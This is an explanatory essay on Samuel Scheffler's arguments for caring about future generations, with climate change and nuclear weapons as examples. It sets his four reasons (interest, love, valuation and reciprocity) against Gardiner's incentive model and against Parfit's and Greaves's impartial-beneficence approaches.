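# Samuel Scheffler on climate change, nuclear weapons and our reasons to care about future generations

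## The threats Scheffler has in mind and why he thinks people care too little

Samuel Scheffler (born 1951) is an American moral and political philosopher at New York University. Since 2012 he has argued that the living depend, much more than they notice, on the survival of people they will never meet. The argument belongs to intergenerational ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what the living have reason to do or give up for people who do not exist yet. Many philosophers in that field start from a duty to promote the well-being of later generations, or at least not to wreck it. Scheffler accepts that such duties exist, but he doubts that they are our only reasons to care about future generations, or that enough people will act on them. He looks for further reasons in things that people already value.

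Scheffler developed these ideas over roughly a decade. In March 2012 he gave the Tanner Lectures at Berkeley under the title *The Afterlife*. By "afterlife" he meant the continued life of other people after one's own death. He calls this the collective afterlife to distinguish it from the survival of a soul, which he does not believe in. The lectures became the book *Death and the Afterlife* in 2013, and that September he made the case in a New York Times essay, *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*. His Uehiro Lectures at Oxford, dated 2015 but given in early 2016, grew into *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), his fullest treatment of the subject. A later handbook chapter, *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2021), addresses most directly what will get people to act.

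### Climate change and nuclear proliferation

Scheffler names two threats repeatedly in these works, climate change and nuclear proliferation. Near the end of the 2012 lectures, he gives them as examples of problems that people can do something about. He reasons that although nobody can arrange to survive their own death, the living can improve humanity's chances of going on after them, and he calls this a stroke of good fortune. In the 2013 essay he writes more bluntly that there are serious threats to humanity's survival and that some of the most pressing are human-made, "like those posed by climate change and nuclear proliferation". In the 2021 chapter he presents the same two threats as the problems that people need more motivation to solve.

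Scheffler uses climate change and nuclear weapons to raise the question of why humanity's survival matters, then says little more about them. If humanity were certain to survive whatever anyone did, the answer would make little practical difference. His argument needs only the premises that the danger is real and that present conduct affects it, and he offers no climate or nuclear policy. He presents the disasters in his work, such as an asteroid that destroys the earth thirty days after one's death, as thought experiments about what people value, not as forecasts.

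By some estimates, climate change and nuclear war are not the threats most likely to end human history. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's existence, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in a thousand for nuclear war and the same for climate change, according to a review of his book *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books. He puts it at one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in ten for artificial intelligence. Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, who reviewed Scheffler's 2018 book critically, also thinks that biotechnology and AI arguably pose the greater danger of extinction. I don't think this weakens Scheffler's case much, because he cares about more than bare survival. He wants the chain of generations to continue under conditions in which people can flourish, and a much hotter world, or one recovering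 from a nuclear war, could lack those conditions even if humanity survived.

### Who counts as a future generation

Scheffler uses "future generations" to mean people "who won't be born until after all of us are gone". This is narrower than the everyday sense, which includes today's grandchildren. A child born this year might live into the 2130s, in which case nobody born before then would belong to a future generation by his definition.

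Much climate harm will affect people whose lives overlap with ours. Thomas Sinclair (2020), in *Why should we care if humans die out?*, described a world on course for 3°C of warming by the end of the century under the policies of the time. The people who would live through that are alive now, or will be the children, pupils and neighbours of people alive now. Dominic Wilkinson, in *Not content with temporal parochialism*, his report on the first Uehiro lecture, records Scheffler's point that climate policy affects people with whom we might have relationships, and that relationships already explain why someone would accept a sacrifice. The remaining puzzle concerns people whose lives will not overlap with ours at all.

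This makes the philosophical question cleaner and narrower than the political one. A government can have ample reason to cut emissions for the sake of people who will be alive in 2080, and to avoid nuclear war for the sake of its present citizens. Distant generations make a difference at the margin, for example in how much weight to give to sea levels that will keep rising for centuries, or in how much worse it would be for a war to kill everyone than to kill nearly everyone.

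Scheffler also insists on the word "generations". He thinks of later people as successors, each cohort produced by the one before it, and asks why this sequence should continue. He does not mean that anyone should favour their own bloodline. *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* (2021), a blog essay on the book, raises an objection. Suppose that aliens kidnapped the residents of Kathmandu and raised their offspring without any knowledge of human culture. The biological chain would continue, yet most of Scheffler's reasons for caring about it would no longer seem to apply, which suggests that the inheritance of culture matters more than the succession of births. Scheffler had considered a similar case in 2012. He allowed that a new species of nonhuman persons might be some consolation for the end of humanity, but doubted that it would seem just as good. He also held that human survival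 matters to us even though later people will hold values that we would not welcome. The objection weakens the link between his reasons and ordinary descent, but it changes little about climate change or nuclear weapons, since any realistic catastrophe would destroy the culture along with the people who carry it.

### Temporal parochialism

Scheffler begins explaining why people do too little by contrasting space and time. In a globalized world, people have come to recognize and care about how their actions affect strangers on the other side of the planet. Over the same period, according to Wilkinson's account of the lecture, they have grown more isolated from their ancestors and descendants. They treat the moral concerns of the past as irrelevant to their own time, and they struggle to feel moved by the troubles of future people. Scheffler calls this condition temporal parochialism. In his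 1944 essay *What Is a Classic?*, which Scheffler lists in the bibliography of his 2018 book, T. S. Eliot made a related complaint about "a provincialism, not of space, but of time", though Eliot was thinking of the dead.

The parochialism he describes is more a lack of ideas than of feeling, because people care about future generations but have no good way to articulate their concern. In his abstract for the first of the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures* (2015), he writes that most people in contemporary liberal societies have no developed view of why it is valuable for humanity to continue, or of which values they hope later people will realize. They also lack norms for activities of theirs that affect later generations or that depend on the expectation that there will be some. Yet he adds that they are "hardly indifferent to the fate of our successors", and he points to the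 passion that climate change arouses.

People's passion about climate change is ambiguous evidence for that claim, because Scheffler thinks much of the harm will fall on people whom we know or will know. A parent who marches for a climate treaty may be thinking of a daughter and not of anyone born after 2130. Such passion shows that people care about the coming decades, but Scheffler needs his thought experiments to show that they care about future generations in his restricted sense. In those experiments, he removes every threat to people now alive and asks whether the end of humanity would still dismay us.

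Scheffler confines the charge to liberal societies, which implies that other societies have had richer ideas about past and future generations. Some traditions plainly have. The handbook that contains his 2021 chapter also has chapters on kaitiakitanga, a Māori idea of guardianship, and on African and Latin American approaches to relations between generations. It is harder to establish whether such ideas ever protected distant generations. Greaves observes that through most of history each generation mostly did the best it could for itself and still handed on the Earth roughly as it had found it. Earlier societies had little power to do otherwise, so any good record they have may owe more to their limited technology than to their ideas about posterity.

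### What people take for granted, and what duty leaves out

Another part of Scheffler's explanation comes from his 2012 lectures. People take humanity's survival so completely for granted that they rarely think about it. Everyone has feared their own death, but hardly anyone, outside fiction and philosophy, has had to live with the expectation that the human race is about to end. So when people ask whether their own survival or humanity's matters more to them, they compare a loss they fully expect with a good they have never had cause to doubt. Scheffler thinks this comparison misleads them, and that the fair test is to imagine being as sure of humanity's imminent end as they are of their own. He also mentions the danger that people who expect a life after death may accept the end of life on earth too readily and feel less urgency about preventing it.

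In the nuclear age, many people did stop taking humanity's survival for granted, at least for a time. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of "universal death" in the 1950s, and in the early 1980s Jonathan Schell and Carl Sagan described in detail how a nuclear war might end humanity. The New York Review of Books credits Sagan's "nuclear winter" hypothesis with helping to move Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to negotiate reductions in their arsenals. Scheffler's account would predict such a response. But the people who feared a nuclear war in 1983 also feared dying in it, so it is hard to tell how much of the pressure for arms control came from concern for people who would never be born.

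Scheffler thinks philosophers have made matters worse by treating the subject almost entirely as one of duty. In *Temporal Parochialism and Its Discontents*, the first chapter of the 2018 book, he describes philosophers as concentrating on moral responsibility and searching for a principle of beneficence, or promoting people's well-being, that could solve the puzzles about choices that affect who will exist. In 2012 he had argued that this emphasis does harm because talk of obligation encourages the living to see themselves as powerful and their successors as dependants, and so to see concern for the future as a burden. It also hides how the living depend on their successors. In the NPR interview *A Philosopher's 'Afterlife'*, he said that people who try to make others take human survival seriously often appeal to what we owe our descendants, and that this leaves out how much we need them.

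Sinclair gives a reason to think that the duty of beneficence is weak as well as burdensome. Most people will go far out of their way to avoid harming someone, but far fewer will do as much to improve a stranger's life; murder is much rarer than failing to give to a life-saving charity. The stricter duty not to harm would be the natural one to invoke on behalf of future people, but it runs into the non-identity problem. A change in climate policy changes who is born, so the people born into a damaged world cannot complain that they would otherwise have been better off, and the case for protecting them has to rest on beneficence instead.

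Scheffler somewhat exaggerates the shortcomings of his own discipline. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, complain that he engages with almost no other scholarship on his central question and that other writers had already discussed most of his ideas in detail. His bibliography includes Dieter Birnbacher's 2009 paper "What Motivates Us to Care for the (Distant) Future?", so the question of motivation was not new. His charge of one-sidedness is more accurate for the literature on population ethics than for the whole field.

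In the 2021 chapter, Scheffler argues that humanity will survive only if enough people are "strongly and stably motivated" to deal with the threats, and that the sense of moral obligation may not be robust or reliable enough to supply all of that motivation. He calls this possible shortfall a motivational deficit, and he presents his four other kinds of reason as supplementing moral motives. A society in which most people sincerely believed they had duties to posterity would therefore still have a motivational deficit if that belief tended to give way whenever acting on it required sacrifice.

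### Gardiner's rival explanation

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington and the editor of the handbook in which Scheffler's chapter appears, has a different explanation of why people neglect future generations. In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), he attributes much of the failure on climate change to the situation each generation faces. Burning fossil fuels brings immediate benefits, but many of the worst harms come later, to people who cannot vote, bargain or retaliate. Each generation therefore has an incentive to pass the harms on. The next generation inherits the damage and the same incentive, and does likewise.

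Suppose that each generation can gain a benefit *b* by polluting, but doing so causes harm *c* to the next generation, and *c* is larger than *b*. If every generation pollutes, each one after the first ends up with *b* − *c*, which is less than the zero it would have had if all had held back. But by the time a generation chooses, its predecessor has already polluted or held back, so polluting still adds *b* and restraint adds nothing. Two neighbours with a similar problem could make a deal or punish each other for cheating, but generations that never overlap can do neither, and the first generation would have nothing to gain from a deal anyway.

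Scheffler would object to the model's assumption that a generation loses nothing when it ruins its successors' prospects. If he is right, people's own lives and projects then lose some of their point, a loss we can call *d*. A generation that understood its situation would hold back whenever *d* was greater than *b*. Scheffler in effect believes that *d* is large and that people overlook it, while Gardiner's explanation works only if *d* is small or has little influence on what people do. But even if *d* is large, someone who cares a great deal about humanity's fate can still gain by leaving the sacrifices to others, because one person's emissions make almost no difference to that fate. Scheffler's account of what a generation should want doesn't explain how its members can coordinate.

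Gardiner has the better explanation of why climate change persists. Sinclair described environmental movements growing extraordinarily fast while global emissions kept rising. Those activists had no trouble articulating their concern. An economy that rewarded emitting stood in their way, and richer ideas about posterity would not by themselves have changed those rewards.

Other cases fit his account less well. Nuclear weapons may provide security now and leave some of the risk to later generations, but a nuclear war could come at any time and would kill the people who had built the weapons, so nuclear danger is only loosely a matter of passing on burdens. Rivalry between states that exist at the same time explains more of it than either philosopher's theory does. The neglect of cheap precautions is another poor fit. According to Ord's figures, as reported in The New York Review of Books,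 the world spends less than a hundredth as much on preventing its own technological destruction as it does on ice cream. With *b* that small, even a modest conscious concern for posterity ought to produce more spending. Scheffler can explain the neglect, since on his view people do not think about a danger to something they take for granted. An economist would add that each country hopes another will pay, which is probably part of the explanation too.

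Incentives between generations do not always encourage recklessness. Fikri Pitsuwan, an economist at ETH Zurich, modelled a series of generations that each experiment with a risky technology, which brings private benefits and may cause a temporary catastrophe. He found a range of possible equilibria, some with too much experimentation and others with too little. So the fact that one generation gains while another bears the risk does not by itself determine how badly things will go.

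The two explanations can both be true, and Marion Hourdequin, in *Intergenerational Ethics and Climate Change*, treats asymmetries of power and problems of motivation as separate difficulties. But they predict different results. If Gardiner is right, behaviour should improve when the incentives or rules improve, even if people's ideas about posterity stay the same. A 2014 experiment by Oliver Hauser and colleagues, which Scheffler also lists in his bibliography, gives some support to this view. Groups sharing a resource usually left nothing for the next group when each member chose alone, but usually preserved it when they decided by binding vote. If Scheffler is right, making people more aware of how much they depend on their successors should increase what they will give up for people born after 2130, even with costs and rules held fixed. The best test would compare both what communities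 preserve and what they profess, using communities that face the same costs but differ in how much they think about ancestors and successors.

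## Four reasons to care that do not rest on duty

### The infertility scenario

Scheffler's evidence that people depend on their successors comes mainly from two imagined catastrophes. In one, a person lives out a normal life knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. Scheffler expects most people to react with dismay, but the case combines the loss of future generations with the early deaths of loved ones who outlive that person. He therefore turns to the infertility scenario, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992). In the novel, nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years, and the last generation is growing older. Nobody dies sooner than they otherwise would. As in the real world, everyone alive will be dead before long, but no new people will replace them.

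Scheffler predicts widespread apathy and despair. People would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He argues that the prospect would still seem catastrophic if robots could look after the youngest people in old age, so a selfish fear of being left without care doesn't fully explain the reaction. He infers that people's confidence in what they do depends partly on expecting strangers to live after them, and that humanity's survival also matters to them in its own right.

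According to Corvino's *Why we need future generations* (2022), Harry Frankfurt, a philosopher who commented on the lectures, observed that people may enjoy a long-term project for intrinsic reasons, such as intellectual stimulation. The philosopher Mark Johnston raised a broader objection in *Death and the Afterlife*, a Boston Review piece on the 2013 book. He called the joys of eating, conversation, music and raising children "self-standing", meaning they are legitimate whatever happens later.

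Scheffler had already conceded part of this in the lectures. He thought that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever in an infertile world, and that friendship would keep considerable importance. A hotel on a Monopoly board would matter to the players as much as it does now, since it never mattered outside the game. But he suspected that some of these goods depend on the future more than they seem to. Friends' other pursuits usually enrich the friendship, which might suffer if those pursuits lost their point. Games may appeal partly as a rest from things that really matter, and that appeal would be weaker if few things mattered.

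Johnston is probably right about the simplest pleasures, and Scheffler admits that all predictions here, including his own, are speculative. But Scheffler needs to claim only that many activities would lose their value, and it is hard to see how long-term medical research, for example, could keep all of its value.

### Interest

In his second Uehiro lecture, Scheffler argued that people have at least four kinds of reason to protect their successors, "quite apart from considerations of beneficence", in the words of his summary for the University of Oxford.

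Reasons of interest rest on the premise that much of what people do would be worth less if humanity died out soon after them. People have an interest in spending their lives on worthwhile things, so they have an interest in humanity's survival. Cancer research, for example, depends on future generations because a cure may be many decades away, and even a cure found tomorrow would do most of its good over the generations that followed. Scheffler finds it unsurprising that researchers would give up on a goal they could no longer reach, and more striking that so many people already work cheerfully towards goals they expect others to reach after they are dead.

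The same reasoning covers work with no practical goal. Meijers and Wolters mention preserving and enriching a cultural heritage, and Greaves cites Scheffler's example of the philosopher who would hate to be merely "a solipsistic scribbler labouring at a private diary". Scheffler denies that this makes concern for the future fundamentally selfish, since he thinks our successors' survival is in our interest partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that, if so, the reason of interest adds nothing to his other reasons.

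Johnston saw a danger in the idea that people can live worthwhile lives only if others live worthwhile lives after them. Humanity will end some day, if only because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable. On this view, the last generation would not have worthwhile lives, so neither would the generation before it, and so on back to the first. Johnston compared this to a Ponzi scheme. Scheffler can avoid the regress because of what he conceded about pain and friendship. If the last people can still have some good things in their lives, then earlier generations who worked for their benefit did something worthwhile.

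### Love

The thought of human extinction saddens people, and Scheffler does not think the failure of their own projects fully explains why. People who love someone are distressed when harm threatens that person, and they see reasons to prevent it. Scheffler believes many people have a similar attachment to humanity. If they do, they have reasons of love to want the chain of generations to continue in good conditions.

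He quotes with approval the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, and *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* reproduces the quotation. Bennett confessed to a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for the continuation of human life, and thought it would be a great shame if "this great biological and spiritual adventure" stopped. By "unprincipled" he presumably meant that he did not derive the preference from any moral principle but simply cared about his own species.

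Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that attachment to humanity explains our concern for its future better than the wish to contribute to it does. A dying woman who has finished her work and has no plans beyond the month might still grieve at the thought of humanity ending in the next century, even though this would thwart very little that she has tried to do. Meijers and Wolters also suspect that love is the most basic of the four reasons, since people who did not already care about later generations would hardly devote themselves to projects for them. They then ask whether we are right to value humanity, and doubt that anyone can answer without relying on some moral commitment.

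### Valuation

Reasons of valuation concern the other things that people value. Scheffler thinks that nobody can value a thing while being indifferent to whether it lasts. A marble statue could outlast humanity for a while, but many of the things that people value most are activities and relationships, which exist only as long as somebody takes part in them. His examples include beautiful singing, graceful dancing, warm family celebrations and hilarious jokes. Anyone who values such things therefore has a reason to want future people to exist and carry them on. Scheffler also writes that "the future of humanity is the future of value", because valuing itself would end with the last person.

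Traditions are the clearest case. In the 2012 lectures, Scheffler described them as practices people devise to preserve what they value beyond a single lifetime or generation. A person who joins a tradition can see themselves as looking after values that will later belong to someone else.

Greaves regards love of humanity as a special case of valuation, in which the thing valued is humanity. Someone can still have a reason of valuation without a reason of love. A misanthrope devoted to Bach, for example, would have such a reason to want there to be musicians in 2200.

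### Reciprocity

Future generations depend on the living for their existence and for the condition of the world they inherit. Scheffler argues that the living also depend on future generations, for the worth of many activities and for their own peace of mind. Corvino quotes him calling these "relations of genuine mutual dependence". For example, a cancer researcher can help patients in the next century to survive, and her work is worth doing partly because those patients will be there to benefit. Scheffler expects people who care about reciprocity in ordinary life to find this relationship similar enough to care about it too.

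In 2012, Scheffler tested whether future people themselves help us or only our present belief in them does. He imagined that humanity was about to die out and that an all-powerful being offered either to restore its future or to give everyone a drug that made them falsely believe in one. He expected us to think the drug a much worse offer, since it would only make our activities seem to matter. People apparently take the worth of what they do to depend on whether they will really have successors. Scheffler allows that they could be mistaken about this, though he finds that implausible for goals like curing cancer.

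Even so, this is a strange kind of reciprocity. A person who returns a favour is responding to something another person did. Future people do nothing for us on purpose, and they cannot respond to bad treatment by refusing to exist. Scheffler accepts in the 2021 chapter that we cannot "in any straightforward sense interact" with people who will live long after our deaths. Meijers and Wolters also question his claim that the reason is not a moral one, since people who return favours may do so at least partly because they think it morally right.

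Corvino has a different objection. He thinks people's dependence on their successors for meaning is too weak to support much reciprocity. He imagines aliens who secretly release a virus that will make everyone infertile. They tell one cancer researcher, and threaten to kill her if she reveals it within a year. She knows that nobody will carry on her work, but Corvino thinks her salary, her reputation and the pleasure of solving hard problems could keep her working. He expects her to stop only when the news gets out and investors withdraw their money. In his view, the living need future generations mainly for economic reasons, because companies invest in research and development when they expect to have future customers.

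The example weakens Scheffler's prediction about how people would behave more than it weakens his claim about value. A researcher who carries on only for the salary and the puzzles has lost what made cancer research more worthwhile than solving crosswords. But reciprocity is still the least convincing of his four reasons. Our dependence on future people gives us a stake in their existence, which reasons of interest already cover, and it is hard to see why it would also mean that we owe them anything.

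### An engineer's reasons

One of Scheffler's recurring examples is work on making bridges and other structures safe in earthquakes. An engineer who does this work could have all four kinds of reason. Suppose she develops a better way to strengthen bridges in a city where a great earthquake strikes on average once in 500 years. If the risk is the same every year, there is about a four-in-five chance that no such earthquake will strike in the next 110 years, by which time almost everyone now alive will have died. The people her technique eventually saves will probably belong to future generations in Scheffler's restricted sense.

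She has a reason of interest to care about them, because her career would lose much of its point if nobody were there to cross the bridges. If she loves humanity, she wants the people of that century to be safe, and would want this even if someone else had designed the bridges. She may also value the craft she learned from older engineers and the life of a city that her bridges hold together, neither of which can continue without people. The people who cross the bridges will rely on her calculations, and she relies on there being such people for the calculations to matter. She can recognize all these reasons without estimating how many people will ever live or adding up their well-being.

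If she left engineering for a job whose results nobody would need after a week, she would lose most of her reasons of interest in earthquake safety, but love of humanity would still give her a reason to vote for the money to strengthen the bridges.

### Valuing and the conservative disposition

All four reasons begin with things that people already value. As Scheffler defined it in 2012, valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, regarding those emotions as warranted, and treating facts about it as reasons to act. In his third Uehiro lecture he gave the example of an antique rug that has been in a family for generations. Its owner may agree that other antique rugs are just as fine, but she has attachment-based reasons to look after this one that she does not have for the others.

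Scheffler connects them with a form of conservatism that he adapts from G. A. Cohen, an Oxford political philosopher. Cohen defended "a bias in favor of existing value", and explained it by comparing two ways to increase total value by five units. We could add something worth five and destroy nothing, or add something worth ten and destroy something worth five. A utilitarian, who cares only about the total, is indifferent between them. Cohen thought every sane person would regret the destruction to some degree, even if something better replaced what was destroyed.

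Scheffler agrees, but he traces the bias to the nature of valuing. To value a thing is to be attached to it, and nobody can be acquainted with, and so attached to, things that have never existed. I may look forward to the friends I will make in ten years, but I cannot be attached to them as I am to the friends I have now. Scheffler sees nothing irrational in this conservative disposition, because he cannot see what the alternative would be. Stronger reasons can outweigh it, and it leaves people free to create new things.

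A disposition to preserve what exists can support concern for people who do not yet exist, because many of the things that people are attached to extend through time and need new members to continue. For example, a woman devoted to a choir that has been singing for two centuries cannot be attached to its singers of 2150, whom she will never meet. But if she wants the choir to last, she must care whether anyone joins it. In the same way, people attached to humanity as it exists now have a reason to want future generations. Scheffler adds that humans have always experimented with new ways of living, so anyone who wants to preserve humanity must want it to go on changing.

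Attachment-based reasons apply only to people who have the attachments. Scheffler believes most people do. Meijers and Wolters note that he also allows for weaker reasons, not dependent on attachment, to protect future generations.

### What people love when they love humanity

Scheffler holds that we typically love humanity, and the moral philosopher R. Jay Wallace asks what it is that we love. If it were only a biological species, any surviving *Homo sapiens* would satisfy us, however they lived. Wallace argues that we love humanity in an "enriched" sense, as a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings through its history. *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* supports him with a story in which aliens crash on an earth where humans have become infertile. The aliens absorb human culture and are soon arguing with the last ageing humans about whether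 Hamlet was really mad. Those humans might still regret the end of their species, but less than if all human culture died with them.

Wallace thinks that love of humanity in this sense gives us reasons to care about future generations, but not to care directly about individual future people. The woman who loves the choir wants there to be singers, and wants them to be well enough to sing, but she need not care about any of them for their own sake. Wallace adds that the good of humanity and the good of individuals could conflict. Social conditions that met most people's basic needs might stifle great cultural achievements, a worry he finds in Nietzsche. Someone whose only motive was love of humanity in the enriched sense might then prefer the achievements to those conditions.

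Scheffler can reply that he wants humanity to flourish as well as survive, and that it would not be flourishing if most of its members were miserable. This answer works well when the danger is a general collapse, such as one caused by a large nuclear war, but less well when the harms fall on a minority. Suppose that in 2200 rising seas drive several million people from their homes, while universities and orchestras carry on as usual further inland. Humanity in Wallace's sense might still be flourishing. The displaced people's suffering would still matter, and we would have to explain why by appealing to what happens to them as individuals.

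## The dispute with impartial beneficence

### Why the date should not matter

Scheffler's main opponents hold that we should care about people in 2300 for the same reason we should care about strangers on another continent. Both groups' lives can go well or badly, and it is better if they go well. This view includes temporal neutrality, the claim that when something happens makes no difference in itself to how much it should matter.

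The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017), whose work set the terms of the debate, defended this position with everyday cases. In *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*, he imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The child did not exist when he left the glass, but that does not seem to excuse him. Parfit also criticized discounting future effects at a fixed yearly rate. At five per cent, a billion deaths five centuries from now would matter less than a single death next year, so a government using that rate would hardly care whether its nuclear waste leaked in 2500. Distant effects are usually harder to predict, but Parfit thought the link between distance and predictability too rough to justify a fixed discount.

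### A climate policy that is worse for nobody

If future people matter as much as we do, the obvious objection to damaging the climate is that it harms them. Parfit found a flaw in that objection and called it the non-identity problem.

Suppose a large country can either phase out fossil fuels quickly or go on burning them for fifty years. The two policies would lead people to take different jobs, live in different towns and have children with different partners. Even couples who would have met anyway would conceive at different times, and a child conceived more than a month earlier or later would grow from a different egg and sperm and so be a different person. Much smaller events can also change who is born. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Parfit mentions a 1974 British miners' strike that made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands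 of conceptions. He thought that after a century or two, nobody alive under one policy would have been born under the other.

Suppose the country goes on burning fossil fuels, and in 2250 a woman lives in a delta town that floods every spring. Her life is hard but well worth living. Neither she nor anyone else alive in 2250 can complain that a better climate policy would have made them better off, because under that policy they would never have existed. Although continuing to burn fossil fuels has made life in the delta much worse than it could have been, it has not made anyone who lives there worse off.

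Parfit was sure that such a policy is still open to objection, and was inclined to think the objection just as strong as if the policy had been worse for particular people. He tested this with two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. One would treat women during pregnancy, so that 1,000 children a year are born healthy instead of with a certain disability. The other would advise women to postpone conception for two months, so that 1,000 healthy children are born each year instead of 1,000 different children with the disability. Only the first programme makes any child better off than it would otherwise have been. Parfit judged the two equally worthwhile, and concluded that the part of morality concerned with human welfare does not fundamentally depend on whether our acts are worse for particular people.

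This led Parfit to beneficence. He proposed that if the same number of people will live whatever we do, an outcome is worse if the people who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle implies that the climate policy makes the outcome worse, provided the policy does not change how many people live. Most large policies do change this, so he needed a wider principle, which he called Theory X. It would have to be a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes containing different numbers of people.

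The simplest candidate ranks outcomes by total well-being. It implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one in which everyone flourishes, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ranking by average well-being avoids this, but he thought that implausible too. He was still working on the problem at the end of his life. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), he argued that causing someone to have a life worth living can benefit that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them.

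According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, some philosophers respond to the problem by arguing that an act can wrong a person without leaving them worse off, and others look for the fault in the agent's motives or character. Scheffler's attachment-based reasons avoid the problem, because someone who wants humanity to flourish in 2250 has a reason to oppose the climate policy whoever is alive then.

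### The case from scale

Greaves thinks the natural reaction to our growing power over the future is that with power comes responsibility. She spells this out with a utilitarian axiology, on which everyone's welfare matters equally, and a "fairly conservative" estimate that 10¹⁶ people are still to come. She considers a 0.00001% increase in the chance of imminent extinction about as bad as a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, roughly the share of the world's population that died in the Black Death. An additional one-in-ten-million chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives is an expected loss of a billion lives, about a tenth of the population expected later this century.

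The estimate of 10¹⁶ corresponds to ten billion lives per century for a hundred million years. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) expect 10¹⁴ further lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. If it spreads across the Milky Way, the figure is 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if there are also conscious digital beings. The largest scenarios dominate any average, since even a 0.01% chance of filling the galaxy with biological humans adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on taking such small probabilities at face value. The comparison with the Black Death holds even if humanity never spreads across the galaxy, but it depends on humanity lasting a long time. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the same increase in extinction risk would mean ten million fewer expected lives, rather than a billion fewer.

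### Scheffler's objections

Scheffler objects to making our concern for future generations depend on a theory that ranks whole populations, though he does not deny that their welfare matters. *Attachment and Axiology*, a chapter of the 2018 book, describes the opposing approach, in which a population axiology is meant to identify the best outcomes and a principle of beneficence based on it is meant to specify our responsibilities for bringing them about. But no axiology is generally accepted, and Scheffler thinks it is a mistake to suppose that we have no good reason to care about future generations until one is.

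How much the lack of agreement about axiology matters depends on the threat. All plausible axiologies will count the flooded delta as worse than a dry one with the same number of people. They disagree much more about extinction. The total view implies an immense loss. The average view implies a loss only if later lives would have been better than the average life so far. If outcomes can be bad only by being bad for someone, the absence of future people is no loss, however terrible the end might be for the people alive at the time. So the lack of agreement hardly affects the case against severe warming, but it affects how much worse it would be for a nuclear war to kill everyone than to kill nearly everyone. Greaves and MacAskill reply that their case still holds under several plausible changes of axiology. It also covers ways of improving the distant future other than preventing extinction,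 so someone who sees no loss in people never being born could still accept part of it.

Scheffler's next objection would remain even if philosophers agreed on an axiology. In his third Uehiro lecture, *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations*, he asks "what claim is the preferred axiology supposed to have on our motives?" He sees no reason to assume that people do care, or should care, which population outcome a theory ranks highest. Greaves has a good answer to the "should". Nearly everyone agrees that we have some moral reason to make things go better, so if one outcome is far better than another, we have a strong reason to bring it about. She adds that this need not involve duty, since some utilitarians do without the idea of obligation entirely. On whether people do care, she concedes that pointing out what they already value has practical advantages.

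He also argues that temporal neutrality is impossible for attachments, since nobody can be attached to what has never existed. A critic might answer that we should therefore give up attachments. Scheffler replies that this would make every attachment irrational, whatever its date, and so would not show that sensitivity to time is wrong. He has since extended the argument in *One Life to Lead* (2025). Most people would rather have suffered two hours of pain yesterday than face one hour tomorrow, a preference Parfit thought irrational. Thomas Nagel explains in the *London Review of Books* that Scheffler finds it appropriate, because we can still prevent or prepare for tomorrow's pain.

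Scheffler does not claim that a death in 2300 matters less than a death in 2030, and his argument does not show that it does. The economist Tyler Cowen writes in Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler’s stance on time neutrality* (2025) that neutrality may fail for personal decisions and still govern impersonal judgements of social welfare. That seems right. A finance ministry deciding how safely to bury nuclear waste has no attachments like ours to an old friend or a family rug, and Scheffler gives it no reason to discount future harm. His argument shows that temporal neutrality can't be the whole of our attitude to the future, which is compatible with Parfit's point about the broken glass.

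The two approaches differ over what should survive. Greaves and MacAskill count as "human" any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. In their largest scenario, nearly all of the 10⁴⁵ lives are digital. Someone who loves humanity could want it to last for millions of years without having the same reason to want this mostly digital future.

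### Greaves's dilemma

Greaves challenges reasons of interest most strongly. These reasons rest on our stake in having successors who give our activities a point. She sees two ways to understand them, the first of which is as prudential reasons, meaning that future generations matter to me because my own life goes better if they exist. She finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give this consideration much weight when quadrillions of people's chance to live at all is at stake. Part of my reason to protect that chance would be that I feel better about my life as I hang out the laundry. She also doubts that the wish to be needed by posterity is healthy. She suggests that mindfulness would encourage people to value what they do here and now without worrying about its use to anyone later.

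Scheffler rejects the prudential reading, since he thinks we have this interest partly because future generations already matter to us. Greaves thinks this leads to the other half of the dilemma. Reasons of interest add nothing to reasons of love and valuation if the basic fact is that future generations matter *to us*, and nothing to the utilitarian account if the basic fact is simply that they matter.

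This answer only partly resolves Scheffler's difficulty. One reason can depend on another and still add to it. Suppose a man spends ten years building a house for his daughter, and she dies before it is finished. He grieves for her, and he has also lost the point of ten years' work. He would not have built the house if he hadn't loved her, but a father who loved his daughter just as much and built nothing would not suffer this further loss. Likewise, a cancer researcher has a stake in the future that someone equally devoted to humanity may lack if their work has no bearing on it. So reasons of interest are not redundant. But apart from her concern for the patients themselves, the researcher has only her wish not to have worked in vain, which is at least partly prudential. That wish is not grotesque as long as it remains a minor consideration, just as the father would be grotesque only if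 he minded more about the house than about his daughter.

Greaves has a different objection to the points about love and valuation. Saying that people love humanity and would be distressed by its end may only describe the fact that they care. Anyone who asked why they *should* care could also ask why they should love humanity, or want beautiful singing to continue after they are gone. Her own explanation is that future generations matter, and that they come to matter to us too because we are "somewhat decent creatures" who recognize this.

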